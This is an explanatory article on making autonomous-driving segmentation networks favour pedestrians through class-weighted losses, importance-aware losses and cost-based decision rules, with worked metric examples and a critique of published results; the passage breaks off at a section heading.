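# Prioritising Pedestrians over Vehicles in Autonomous-Driving Segmentation

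## How pixels are labelled and scored, and why classes compete

Semantic segmentation assigns one class label, such as road, vehicle or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems use it to turn a camera image into a map of the road, vehicles and people ahead. Other software combines this map with further sensor data to decide how to drive. The road-safety survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) notes that everything of one class forms a single region in such a map, so two people walking arm in arm appear as one pedestrian patch.

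Some of the software's mistakes matter far more than others. Brüggemann, Chan and colleagues (2021) note in *Software architecture for human-centered reliability assessment for neural networks in autonomous driving* that confusing a tree with a lamppost is irrelevant, while confusing a pedestrian with the street can be fatal. Engineers can make the software favour pedestrians by changing the labels it learns from, the training, the rule that picks the final label or the design of the network. Any deliberate change of this kind is class emphasis. It involves a trade-off because each pixel carries only one label, so every extra pixel labelled as pedestrian is taken from another class. How large that trade-off looks depends heavily on how the result is scored.

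### From picture to label

A segmentation network learns from pictures that people have labelled by hand. Cityscapes, the standard collection for city streets, has 5,000 finely labelled images. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) report in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* that drawing and checking the outlines took more than an hour and a half per image. They defined 30 classes but dropped the rarest from the benchmark. The remaining 19 include separate classes for people on foot and riders. When two annotators labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of the pixels, or 98% excluding those that either had marked as unclear. The labels used to score networks are therefore slightly uncertain, which matters when two networks differ by only a few tenths of a point.

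For each pixel of a new image, the network computes one raw score z per class. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(c) = exp z(c) / Σₖ exp z(k)

The sum runs over all classes k. The probabilities add up to one, so the pedestrian probability can rise only if others fall. A decision rule then turns them into one label. The default, the Bayes rule, picks the most probable class. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation*, point out that this rule is optimal if all confusions are equally bad. A pixel with a probability of 0.40 for pedestrian, 0.15 for vehicle and 0.45 for background is labelled background, and software that receives only the labels cannot tell that a person was nearly as likely.

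In *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, which presented an early and widely copied design, Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016) wrote that softmax "induces competition between classes". They also trained a version that scored each class independently, and it did about as well. The softmax formula is therefore probably not the main problem, since classes compete whenever each pixel must get a single label.

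Much newer designs keep that last step. *Semantic Prism* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an image generator repaints the street scene in a fixed set of class colours. The closer a painted pixel is to a class's colour, the higher the probability of that class. After a round of corrections, each pixel is given the class with the highest probability.

### What training rewards

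Training adjusts the network's internal numbers so as to make one quantity small, the loss. The usual choice for segmentation is cross-entropy. At each pixel, as the survey *Loss Functions in the Era of Semantic Segmentation* (2023) explains, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Averaged over N pixels:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ(true class of pixel i)

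A pixel whose true class got a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum; at 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.1 it adds 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most. But the formula gives every pixel the same weight, whether it shows sky or a child's coat. The book chapter *Semantic Scene Segmentation for Robotics* (2024) warns that this equal weighting causes problems when the classes are unbalanced, and *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) lists the same weakness. A common remedy is to multiply each pixel's term by a weight for its true class.

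The imbalance between classes is extreme in road scenes. In *SAM-Enhanced Segmentation on Road Datasets*, Tahves, Bellone and colleagues (2026) labelled the pixels in 2,300 frames of the Zenseact Open Dataset, a collection of Northern European driving scenes, and counted the pixels in each class. Background, meaning everything except vehicles, signs and people, fills 97.8% of the pixels. Vehicles fill 1.5%, signs 0.4% and humans, a class that includes cyclists, 0.3%. Humans average about 390 pixels per frame at the 384 by 384 resolution used for the count, the same area as a square about 20 pixels on a side. The average is below 70 pixels in the 99 frames from rainy nights.

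Each class's share of the pixels determines how much it counts in the average loss. Suppose a network gives every human pixel a probability of only 0.5 for human. Raising that probability to 1 would lower the average loss by 0.003 × 0.69, or about 0.002. Raising the network's confidence on background pixels from 99.8% to 100% would lower it by nearly as much without making pedestrians any safer.

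Chan and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a Volkswagen dataset, where drivable surface outnumbers person pixels by more than a hundred to one. They also found that the Bayes rule tends to assign pixels along the borders between classes to the more frequent class. Pedestrians therefore lose pixels around their edges, which affects distant pedestrians most because they are mostly edge. Shelhamer and colleagues found balancing the classes unnecessary, but only about three quarters of their pixels were background, far below 97.8%.

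A class's frequency, meaning how many pixels it fills, is different from its importance, meaning how much harm follows from getting it wrong. Signs and humans fill nearly equal shares of the Zenseact frames, but missing a person is much worse than missing a sign. Road surface fills a large part of most street pictures, and mistakes about it are dangerous too. A weight computed from pixel counts corrects only for rarity, so someone has to judge the harm separately.

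### Counting the mistakes

For any one class, every pixel falls into one of four groups. If the class is pedestrian, a true positive (TP) is a pedestrian pixel with the label pedestrian, and a false negative (FN) is a pedestrian pixel with some other label. A false positive (FP) has the label pedestrian but shows something else. All remaining pixels are true negatives. The common scores are simple ratios:

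- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real pedestrian pixels that the network finds.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of pixels with the label pedestrian that really show one.
- IoU, or intersection over union = TP / (TP + FP + FN). Misses and false alarms both lower it.
- mIoU = the plain average of the IoU of all classes.
- Frequency-weighted IoU = the sum, over all classes, of each class's IoU times its share of the true pixels.
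- Pixel accuracy = correctly labelled pixels of all classes / all pixels.

Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023) describe in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* how mIoU became the standard metric. Pixel accuracy favours common classes. A program that labelled every pixel of the Zenseact frames as background would be 97.8% accurate and would never find a person. In 2007, PASCAL VOC, one of the first segmentation contests, instead used accuracy averaged over classes. That average ignores false positives, so networks could score well by marking objects as larger than they were, and in 2008 the contest switched to mIoU. Most datasets have followed. The all-background program would get an mIoU of about 24% over the four Zenseact classes, which reflects its poor performance better than its pixel accuracy does.

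In the comparison in *Open Vision Banana* (Jadon, Pariza and colleagues, 2026), the best specialised network reaches an mIoU of 84.2% on Cityscapes, and the best of the paper's own general-purpose models, which were adapted from image generators, reaches 76.4%. Scores for individual classes vary widely around these averages. The model in *AD-SAM* (2025) gets an IoU of 98.3% for road and 94.9% for car on Cityscapes, but 0% for trains on BDD100K, another driving dataset, where trains hardly ever appear. Cai and colleagues average the thin and rare classes separately and find that SegFormer-B0, a small and widely used network, scores 61.9% on them, compared with 71.1% overall.

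### One network before and after emphasis

In an invented example of 100,000 pixels, 1,000 show pedestrians, 10,000 show vehicles and 89,000 show background. Pedestrians make up a larger share of these pixels than they do in Zenseact. Each cell gives the number of pixels before and after some form of class emphasis.

| True class | Labelled pedestrian | Labelled vehicle | Labelled background |
|---|---|---|---|
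| Pedestrian (1,000) | 700 → 900 | 100 → 30 | 200 → 70 |
| Vehicle (10,000) | 50 → 200 | 9,500 → 9,350 | 450 → 450 |
| Background (89,000) | 50 → 100 | 400 → 400 | 88,550 → 88,500 |

Before emphasis the network applies the label pedestrian to 800 pixels and is right about 700 of them. Afterwards it applies the label to 1,200 and is right about 900. The scores follow:

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
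| Pedestrian recall | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Pedestrian precision | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Pedestrian IoU | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Vehicle IoU | 90.5% | 89.6% |
| Background IoU | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| mIoU | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| Frequency-weighted IoU | 97.59% | 97.64% |
| Pixel accuracy | 98.75% | 98.75% |

Pixel accuracy does not change, because the gain of 200 correct pedestrian pixels offsets the loss of 150 vehicle pixels and 50 background pixels. mIoU rises by 1.6 points. Pedestrians make up 1% of the pixels but a third of this mIoU, so their 5.6-point gain in IoU adds nearly 1.9 points to the average. Vehicles have ten times as many pixels, but their loss lowers the average by less than 0.3 points. Frequency-weighted IoU barely changes, because it gives pedestrians a weight of only 1%.

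A developer could truthfully report that this emphasis improved overall accuracy or left it unchanged, depending on the score used. But vehicle segmentation got worse, and one in four pixels labelled pedestrian is now a false alarm, up from one in eight. The claim "without losing overall accuracy" therefore means very little unless the score is named. None of these scores measures the effect of a false alarm on the road, such as making the car brake when no one is there. They also don't distinguish a pedestrian mistaken for a vehicle from one mistaken for empty background. Safe mIoU is meant to account for this difference by subtracting a penalty for dangerous confusions.

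mIoU could also have fallen. The number of real pedestrian pixels is fixed, so a little algebra gives the condition: the IoU of a class rises only if new true positives divided by new false positives exceeds the IoU the class already had. In the example 200 new true positives come with 200 new false ones. The ratio is 1, comfortably above 0.636. Chan and colleagues ended up on the wrong side of that line when they replaced the Bayes rule with one that divides each class's probability by how often the class occurs at that position in the image. Average recall for patches of person pixels rose from 48% to 73%. But the 200 test images contained 368 such patches, and the network now reported 857, up from 289. Averaged over the images, IoU for persons fell from 40.7% to 22.3%, and mIoU from 68.8% to 63.6%.

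mIoU and pedestrian IoU can also favour different inputs. In *Hyperspectral vs. RGB for Pedestrian Segmentation in Urban Driving Scenes*, Li, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained the same networks on ordinary colour images and on images built from three selected wavelength bands of a 128-band camera. With U-Net, a common network design, the colour images gave the better mIoU over 19 classes, 47.1% against 44.3%. The selected bands gave the better pedestrian IoU, 20.4% against 18.9%, and the network found 51% of the pedestrian pixels with them, against 38% with the colour images. The results have no error bars, and a difference of 1.5 points in IoU is a weak basis for choosing a camera. Still, a team that went by mIoU alone would have picked the input that missed more pedestrian pixels. Averaged over 19 classes, the 5.6-point gain from the invented example would raise mIoU by only 0.3 points.

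Even the list of classes varies from paper to paper. Shelhamer and colleagues include background. *NatureFusion* (2026), which combines infrared and visible images, reports one mIoU over car and person alone and another over nine classes including background. Tahves and colleagues must have left background out of their Zenseact averages, because the 48.1% they report for their best model in fair daytime weather is the mean of its scores for vehicles (70.0%), signs (35.1%) and humans (39.1%). Leaving background out of the invented example turns a rise of 1.6 points into one of 2.4, from 77.1% to 79.4%, with the same pixel labels.

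Pedestrian IoU can also mislead, because benchmarks usually add up the pixels of the whole test set before dividing, so large objects dominate. Wang and colleagues show a Cityscapes car whose side mirror fills about 2,000 pixels and another car that fills only about 1,000 in total. Suppose one pedestrian close to the camera fills 10,000 pixels and ten others farther off fill 100 each. A network that labels the near one perfectly and misses the other ten has a pedestrian recall of 91%. Cordts and colleagues anticipated this problem and added a second IoU to the Cityscapes benchmark, which gives more weight to the pixels of small people and vehicles than to those of large ones.

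Wang and colleagues score each image or object separately, then examine the lowest scores. On PASCAL Context, a collection of general photographs, their networks averaged between 46% and 60% when scored by image, but every network scored zero on the worst 1% of images for each class.

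## Weighting pedestrians in training: the importance-aware loss of 2017

One way to favour pedestrians is to give their pixels a larger weight in the cross-entropy loss, so that mistakes about them count for more during training. In 2017, *Importance-Aware Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving System*, by Chen, Gong and Yang, proposed a loss function whose weights depend on danger as well as rarity, and reported large gains for pedestrians. Several later papers build on it. The original results are unreliable, but the later experiments show fairly consistently that the network finds somewhat more pedestrian pixels and raises more false alarms.

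### What a class weight does

With a weight w for each class, the loss over N pixels becomes

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ w(cᵢ) log qᵢ(cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the true class of pixel i, and qᵢ(cᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to that class. To see the effect, take a group of pixels that look the same to the network, such as dark blurs near a kerb. Suppose a share p(c) of them really belongs to each class c. Their average loss is

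−Σ_c w(c) p(c) log q(c)

The network can choose any values of q that add up to one. The average is smallest when w(c)p(c)/q(c) is the same for every class, which gives

q(c) = w(c) p(c) / Σₖ w(k) p(k)

The ideal output for each class is proportional to its weight times its true probability, so with equal weights it equals the true probability. The pixel from the previous section has a probability of 0.40 for pedestrian, 0.15 for vehicle and 0.45 for background. If pedestrians have a weight of 2 and the other classes a weight of 1, the ideal outputs are 0.57, 0.11 and 0.32, and the Bayes rule now gives pedestrian instead of background.

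When the only classes are pedestrian and one other, a pedestrian weight of w lowers the threshold for the pedestrian label from 50% to 1/(1 + w), or about 9% for a weight of 10. Weighting therefore mostly changes the labels of doubtful pixels, such as those at the edges of people or on people far away. It does little for a pedestrian the network has missed completely, because a weight of 10 raises a probability of 0.1% only to 1%, and the label stays the same.

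Weighting also means that the network's output no longer matches the true probability. In the example, the network outputs 57% when the true figure is 40%, so any software that uses the number has to divide out the weights first. In this ideal case, engineers could get the same labels by training without weights and multiplying the probabilities by the weights afterwards. Real networks fall short of the ideal, and weights can also affect which visual patterns they learn, so the two methods may give different results.

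### How the importance-aware loss works

Chen and colleagues explain their loss with CamVid, a small collection of street scenes filmed from a car, with 367 training images, 233 test images and 11 classes. They sort the classes into four groups by importance:

- Group 4 (most important): car, pedestrian, bicyclist
- Group 3: road, sidewalk, sign
- Group 2: building, pole, tree, fence
- Group 1 (least important): sky

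Pedestrians and cars share the top importance group, so the ranking does not put pedestrians ahead of vehicles. On Cityscapes the top group is broader, with ten of the 19 classes, including person, car, truck, traffic sign and pole.

The next ingredient is a weight for rarity:

w(c) = median frequency / frequency of c

The frequency of a class is its share of the pixels in the images where it appears, and the median is taken over all classes. As a rough illustration, the Zenseact pixel shares from the previous section would give weights of about 0.01 for background, 0.6 for vehicles and 3.2 for humans, so a human pixel would count about five times as much as a vehicle pixel. Within the top group, only these rarity weights differ between pedestrians and cars.

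The last ingredient is a set of importance factors, which multiply up the levels:

Loss = L₁ + F₁L₂ + F₁F₂L₃ + F₁F₂F₃L₄

L₁ to L₄ are the rarity-weighted losses of the four groups. If every factor were 1.5, errors on buildings would count 1.5 times as much as they would with rarity weighting alone, errors on road 2.25 times and errors on pedestrians about 3.4 times.

The factors change during training. Each is F = f + α, where α is normally 1, and with the default settings

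f = ½ [1.5 Σ(1 − q)² + 0.5 Σq²]

Here q is the probability the network gives to a pixel's correct class. For F₁, the first sum covers the pixels of groups 2, 3 and 4, and the second covers those of group 1. For F₂, the first sum covers groups 3 and 4, and the second covers group 2, and so on. The first sum is large while the network does badly on the more important groups, and it shrinks as the network improves on them.

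The second sum grows as the network becomes more confident about correct labels in the less important group. Because training minimises the total loss, this term has the odd side effect of working against the correct labelling of sky.

Both sums also grow with the number of pixels, so the strength of the emphasis depends on image size. In *Importance-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Efficient Pyramidal Context Network for Navigational Assistant Systems*, Xiang, Wang and Yang (2019) found the original loss unstable and divided the sums by the number of pixels. In their version, each factor lies between 1 and 2.5. They use three groups, so the top group gets two factors and a boost of at most 6.25. Their rarity weights run from about 1.4 to 50, so rarity can easily outweigh importance.

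### The reported gains

Chen and colleagues tried the loss on ENet, a small network built for speed; SegNet, a larger one; and FCN, the early design by Shelhamer and colleagues. The table gives their figures for ENet, which they present as IoU in per cent. In each pair, the first number is for the original network and the second is for ENet with the new loss.

| Class | CamVid | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
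| Pedestrian (person) | 67.2 → 72.3 | 65.5 → 87.7 |
| Bicyclist (rider) | 34.1 → 50.9 | 38.4 → 41.3 |
| Car | 82.4 → 79.1 | 90.6 → 92.4 |
| Sign | 51.0 → 43.7 | 44.0 → 72.9 |
| Truck | no such class | 36.9 → 73.5 |
| Motorcycle | no such class | 38.8 → 24.1 |
| Train | no such class | 48.1 → 27.1 |
| Sky | 95.1 → 88.2 | 90.6 → 96.9 |
| Mean of all classes | 68.3 → 69.9 | 58.3 → 67.5 |

The most striking claim is a 22-point gain for people on Cityscapes. Motorcycles lost almost 15 points even though they are in the top group. Chen and colleagues write that cars and signs improved on CamVid, but in their tables both classes got worse with all three networks.

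### Problems with the comparison

The CamVid figures for the original ENet and SegNet come from Paszke, Chaurasia and colleagues (2016), in *ENet*, and are per-class accuracies, not IoU. ENet's eleven class scores average 68.3, which the paper lists as the class average accuracy, and it lists the IoU separately as 51.3. Mazzini and Schettini (2019), in *Spatial Sampling Network for Fast Scene Understanding*, use the same pair of scores for CamVid and define the class average as the mean accuracy over all classes. Accuracy for a single class is the same as recall, so it does not account for false alarms.

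This invalidates the CamVid comparison for ENet and SegNet. Either the new scores are IoU and the table compares them with recall, or they are also recall and the table contains no evidence that IoU improved. The choice of metric can reverse a ranking, since ENet beats SegNet on class average accuracy by 68.3 to 65.2 but loses on IoU by 51.3 to 55.6.

The original ENet's mean of 58.3 on Cityscapes is indeed an IoU, but the score of 87.7 for people with the new loss is hard to believe. Wang and Pan (2018), in *DSNet for Real-Time Driving Scene Semantic Segmentation*, list an IoU for people of 76.8 with ERFNet, another small network, and 73.6 with their own, though both networks have a slightly better overall mean than ENet with the new loss.

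*Importance-Aware Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen, Gong and Yang, 2018), the longer journal version, gives further reason to doubt the 87.7% IoU. It reports a recall of 89.3% for people using ENet with the importance-aware loss. At that recall, an IoU of 87.7% would require a precision of about 98%. The two versions use different groupings and test images, so this doesn't prove an error, but 87.7% looks much more like a recall figure than an IoU.

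Strangely, the 2017 tables also show the new loss changing many class scores by the same factor in different networks. In eight of the eleven CamVid classes, the ratio of the new score to the original agrees to two decimal places across ENet, SegNet and FCN. The ratio is 1.08 for pedestrians, 1.49 for bicyclists, 1.60 for poles and 0.82 for fences. On Cityscapes, the motorcycle score falls to 0.62 times the original with every network.

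Separately trained networks of different designs would normally vary far more than this. The agreement is even more surprising because another team trained two of the three CamVid baselines. The cause is not clear from the tables, but until someone explains the pattern, the tables are a poor basis for estimating how well the loss works.

Copying baselines was a weakness in any case. Chen and colleagues ran only FCN on CamVid themselves and took the other baselines from earlier papers, so differences in training could account for some of the changes. They also describe the existing networks as treating all classes equally, which is wrong for ENet. Paszke and colleagues trained it with rarity weights of

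w(c) = 1 / ln(1.02 + share of pixels in c)

These weights can reach about 50 for very rare classes. For the Zenseact shares, they would be about 44 for humans, 29 for vehicles and 1.4 for background. The gap between humans and vehicles is much smaller than with median-frequency weights. The 2017 comparison therefore changes the rarity weights and adds importance factors at the same time, so their effects cannot be separated.

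### Separating importance from rarity

The 2018 version repairs much of this. Chen and colleagues retrained every network on the same software, added ERFNet, and compared three losses: equal weights, ENet's rarity weights, and rarity weights with importance factors. They also cut the number of groups to three and reported class accuracy under its proper name. For ENet on Cityscapes, the recall figures in per cent were:

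| Class | Equal weights | Rarity weights | Rarity and importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 83.0 | 88.5 | 89.3 |
| Bicycle | 66.8 | 84.7 | 85.9 |
| Traffic sign | 59.9 | 79.4 | 86.0 |
| Traffic light | 27.9 | 71.9 | 79.0 |

For people, rarity weights account for 5.5 points of the gain and importance factors for only 0.8, which could easily come from chance in training. With SegNet, recall for people rises by 17.6 points, of which 11.4 come from the importance factors. Importance weighting can thus add to the gain from rarity weighting, but how much depends heavily on the network.

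Chen and colleagues also varied α from 1 to 3 and found that average accuracy over all classes stayed generally stable. They conclude that the loss is easy to tune. But the stable average is slightly worrying, because raising α can multiply the emphasis on the top group several times. Either the extra emphasis has little effect, or gains in some classes cancel losses in others.

All of these gains are in recall, as the derivation predicts for any class with a larger weight. Precision is needed to tell whether the network has become better at recognising pedestrians or just applies the label more often.

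### More recall, less precision

Xiang and colleagues provide that missing half. They tested their modified loss in the 2019 paper on navigational assistants and again in a second study, Xiang, Wang and Yang (2019), in *A Comparative Study of High-Recall Real-Time Semantic Segmentation*, with a stronger network. Their formula for ordinary cross-entropy already includes rarity weights, so the comparison should come close to isolating the effect of importance. These are the results for pedestrians, with the mean over all classes in the last column (all in per cent):

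| Network and dataset | Recall | Precision | Pedestrian IoU | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERF-PSPNet, CamVid | 63.7 → 69.1 | 47.8 → 39.3 | 37.6 → 33.5 | 54.3 → 53.2 |
| BiERF-PSPNet, Cityscapes | 87.7 → 88.6 | 71.4 → 69.4 | 64.9 → 63.7 | 60.0 → 60.6 |
| Swift Factorized Network, CamVid | 89.8 → 90.1 | 72.1 → 70.3 | 66.7 → 65.3 | 73.4 → 72.3 |
| Swift Factorized Network, Cityscapes | 94.5 → 94.0 | 78.8 → 76.0 | 75.3 → 72.4 | 72.2 → 67.3 |

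Precision and IoU for pedestrians fell in all four tests. Recall rose in three, but by more than a point in only one. The two Cityscapes tests are weaker evidence about the effect of emphasising pedestrians, because Xiang and colleagues put pedestrians and cars in the middle importance group there. They put classes such as trucks, trains and riders in the top group, partly because pedestrians and cars already scored well.

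The first row shows that higher recall can come with many more false positives. For every 1,000 real pedestrian pixels, the network found 54 more and wrongly labelled about 370 more pixels as pedestrian. The ratio of new correct pixels to new false ones was about 0.15, and IoU would have risen only if it had been above 0.376.

Xiang and colleagues accept this trade-off. They argue that it is better for a self-driving car to detect a pedestrian who isn't there than to miss one and treat the spot as safe road. That is reasonable up to a point, but it doesn't settle how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one pedestrian pixel. Not every vulnerable road user benefited, either. Bicyclists were also in the top group, but in the same CamVid test their recall fell from 47.2% to 42.7% and their precision from 69.4% to 65.6%.

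The one increase in mIoU, from 60.0% to 60.6% on Cityscapes, came from trains rather than people. The IoU for trains rose from 19.9% to 40.8%, which alone adds 1.1 points to an average over 19 classes. The other 18 classes got slightly worse on average.

Wang and Pan built importance into the loss in a different way. They started from focal loss, which shrinks the terms of pixels that the network already labels confidently:

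loss for one pixel = −w(c) (1 − q)^γ log q

The importance-aware loss sets the exponent γ to 0 for people and vehicles, 1 for static objects in traffic and 2 for the least important classes. With γ = 2, a pixel counts a quarter as much as it would with γ = 0 when q = 0.5, and a hundredth as much when q = 0.9. Sky pixels therefore contribute little to training once the network classifies them with fairly high confidence, while pixels showing people keep their full weight.

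Wang and Pan's network had a higher IoU than ERFNet for trucks, buses and trains but a lower IoU for people and cars, though all five classes have γ = 0. The comparison is of limited use because the networks differ in design and Wang and Pan also trained theirs on extra, roughly labelled Cityscapes images, which alone added 4.4 points to its mIoU. They did not test the importance exponents separately.

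### A loss that depends on the kind of mistake

A class weight depends only on a pixel's true class, so mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist is penalised as heavily as mistaking the pedestrian for empty road. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Aware Semantic Segmentation in Self-Driving with Discrete Wasserstein Training*, tried to fix this with a confusion cost matrix, a table of how bad each possible mistake is.

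Their loss is based on the Wasserstein distance, the cheapest way to turn one set of probabilities into another when moving probability between classes has a cost. For a labelled pixel the answer is simple, because all the probability has to move to the true class:

L = Σₖ q(k) d(k, true class)

Here d is the penalty for the mistake, which is zero for the correct class. Suppose the network gives a pedestrian pixel a probability of 0.5 for pedestrian and 0.5 for one other class. Cross-entropy is 0.69 whatever the other class is. If the penalty for confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist is 1 and the penalty for confusing a pedestrian with road is 10, the Wasserstein loss is 0.5 when the other class is cyclist and 5 when it is road. Liu and colleagues also tried squaring the penalties, which changes these losses to 0.5 and 50.

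Unlike weighted cross-entropy, this loss removes uncertainty from the network's output. For pixels that look alike, the average loss is lowest when the network puts all its probability on the single label with the lowest expected penalty. The pixel in the earlier example is pedestrian with probability 0.40, vehicle with 0.15 and background with 0.45. If labelling a pedestrian as background carries a penalty of 10 and every other mistake a penalty of 1, the expected penalty is 0.60 for the label pedestrian, 0.85 for vehicle and 4.15 for background, so the output that minimises the loss is 100% pedestrian. That label is a sensible choice, but the original probabilities can no longer be recovered by dividing out a weight.

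Liu and colleagues' main results look better than those of the importance-aware loss. With ENet on Cityscapes and squared costs, they report 90.9 for people, 46.3 for motorcycles and a mean of 69.3. However, their table repeats the 2017 figures for the original networks and the importance-aware loss, so the comparison has all the problems of those figures.

Another of their experiments, which does not rely on the 2017 figures, trains a network on labelled scenes from a video game and adapts it to real Cityscapes images without using their labels. The best version of the Wasserstein loss raised the IoU for people from 61.7% to 66.2%, and six other classes of road users and vehicles also gained. The mean rose only from 46.5% to 47.3%. If that mean covers the usual 19 classes, the other twelve, less important classes must have lost about 3 points each on average. This experiment is more believable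 evidence that class emphasis can raise IoU for people.

### Why weights can fade

Class weights may also lose their effect in large networks. In *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) found that weights had a clear influence early in training, which diminished as training continued.

The formula for the ideal output suggests why, since weights change that output only where the true class probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Each training pixel has just one label, and a large enough network can memorise them all. For such a network, one class at each pixel has a probability of 1 and the rest have 0, so the weights don't change the ideal output. They affect which pixels the network learns first, but not the labels it ends up giving the training images.

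A pedestrian pixel can also produce a smaller correction during training than a road pixel, despite its larger weight, if the network already assigns its true class a high probability. The correction to the true class's raw score is proportional to w(1 − q), where w is the pixel's weight and q is the probability assigned to its true class. A pedestrian pixel with a weight of 10 and a probability of 0.999 produces a correction of only 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a road pixel with a weight of 1 and a probability of 0.5.

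Byrd and Lipton found that two common techniques restored part of the effect: L2 regularisation, which penalises large internal numbers, and batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network. They found this remedy unsatisfactory, since an engineer who wants pedestrians to count ten times as much should not have to adjust an unrelated penalty to achieve that.

In a reply, *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), Wang, Chatterji and colleagues argued that the weights lose their effect because of cross-entropy rather than the size of the network. Once a network is confident, its cross-entropy shrinks exponentially as the gap between the raw scores grows, so widening the gap by about 2.3 cancels a weight of 10. They showed that the weights keep their effect with losses that shrink more slowly.

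In street scenes, the effect of weighting probably fades only partly, because even human annotators disagree about some pixels, and blurred edges and distant figures stay ambiguous however large the network is. ENet, for example, also uses both L2 regularisation and batch normalisation. The CamVid results of Xiang and colleagues are weak evidence of fading. The importance-aware loss raised pedestrian recall by 5.4 points in the weaker network and by 0.3 in the stronger one, but the stronger network already found 90% of the pedestrian pixels and had less room to improve.

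### Class weights in a 2025 radar study

Weights still matter a great deal where the data are too poor for a network to be sure of anything. Hu, Alsakabi and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending RaDelft 4D Radar with Camera-Assisted Labels*, trained a network to label radar measurements from a car. The radar divides the space around the car into about four million cells per frame, and more than 99% of them are empty. Of the rest, 92% belong to background objects. The loss combines weighted cross-entropy with a term for the overlap between predicted and true regions. The class weights were:

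| Class | Weight |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0.000127 |
| Background objects | 0.0226 |
| Vehicle | 0.393 |
| Bicycle | 2.50 |
| Pedestrian | 5.99 |

A pedestrian cell counts about 15 times as much as a vehicle cell and 47,000 times as much as an empty one. Hu and colleagues report that without such weights, the network labelled nearly everything as empty. They call the weights critical and note that small changes to them significantly shifted the balance between detections and false alarms.

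Even with these weights, the network detected only 28.9% of pedestrians and cyclists, which count as one class in the study, compared with 42.3% of vehicles. The false-alarm rate for pedestrians and cyclists was 0.04%. If that rate covers all the cells, it amounts to about 1,600 false-alarm cells per frame.

Hu and colleagues tried several sets of weights and kept the one whose results came closest to those of an earlier paper, a reasonable choice for a reproduction study. The factor of 15 between pedestrians and vehicles therefore reflects the data and a published benchmark, not an estimate of how much worse it is to miss a person than a car.

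## Changing the decision after training: cost-based rules on Cityscapes

Engineers can also favour pedestrians without retraining the network, by changing only the decision rule that turns its probabilities into labels. This adds almost no computing time, and several rules can use the same network at once. A group at the University of Wuppertal and Volkswagen ran the main experiments on street scenes in 2019. Its most protective rule found nearly every pixel that showed a person, but more than half of the pixels it labelled as a person showed something else. Milder rules look more usable, but all of them depend on accurate probabilities, which segmentation networks often fail to provide.

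### Picking the label with the lowest expected cost

Liu and colleagues built a confusion cost matrix into the loss, but the same kind of table can guide the decision rule instead. Let C(j, k) be the cost of giving a pixel the label j when its true class is k, with a cost of zero for correct labels. If the network gives class k a probability of p(k), the expected cost of label j is

E(j) = Σₖ C(j, k) p(k)

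The rule picks the label with the lowest expected cost. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this principle for classifiers in general.

If every mistake costs 1, the expected cost E(j) is the total probability of all the other classes, 1 − p(j). This cost is lowest for the most probable class, so the Bayes rule is the special case of equal costs. The doubtful pixel from the earlier sections has expected costs of 0.60 for pedestrian, 0.85 for vehicle and 0.55 for background, so the rule labels it background.

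Now suppose that there are only two classes, human and other, and that missing a human costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. If p is the probability of human, the label human has an expected cost of 1 − p and the label other has an expected cost of 1,000p. The label human is cheaper when

1 − p < 1,000p, or p > 1/1,001

The pixel is therefore labelled human once the probability of that class passes about 0.1%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. A class weight of 1,000 in training would ideally give the same threshold, but an engineer can change a cost matrix in a minute, without retraining.

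The maximum likelihood rule takes its costs from class frequency. If class k makes up a share f(k) of the training pixels, every mistake about a pixel of class k costs 1/f(k), whatever the wrong label is. The expected cost becomes

E(j) = Σₖ p(k)/f(k) − p(j)/f(j)

The sum is the same for every label, so the label with the lowest cost is the one with the largest p(j)/f(j), its probability divided by the frequency of its class. By Bayes' theorem, this ratio is proportional to the probability of seeing such an image if the pixel's true class were j, which gives the rule its name.

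This rule implies costs, although it looks neutral because nobody has to write them down. Cityscapes has roughly 25 road pixels for every person pixel (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019, *MetaFusion*), so mistaking a person for road costs 25 times as much as the reverse, and the threshold for choosing person over road is about 4%. In the Volkswagen dataset, the ratio is about 115 and the threshold about 0.9%. A missed pedestrian counts more than four times as much there, only because the data include motorways and country roads where few people walk. Walls, fences and poles are about as rare as pedestrians in Cityscapes, so the rule favours them about as strongly.

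In their Volkswagen experiment, Chan and colleagues computed the class frequencies separately for each position in the image. The network completely missed 36% of the patches of person pixels under the Bayes rule, compared with 17% under maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood would divide by zero wherever a class never appears in training, so they set a minimum frequency of 0.00001. If sky fills a position in 90% of the training images and people never appear there, a person probability of little more than 0.001% beats a sky probability of 99.9%. In practice, maximum likelihood scattered small patches of pavement and similar surfaces across the upper part of the image.

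Using separate class frequencies for each position in the image can also help. In a deliberately awkward test, Chan and colleagues cropped a picture so that a person stood where the network tended to predict a sign. The rule labelled the person as a sign when it used one frequency per class for the whole image, but found nearly the whole person when it used frequencies for each position.

### Three cost matrices

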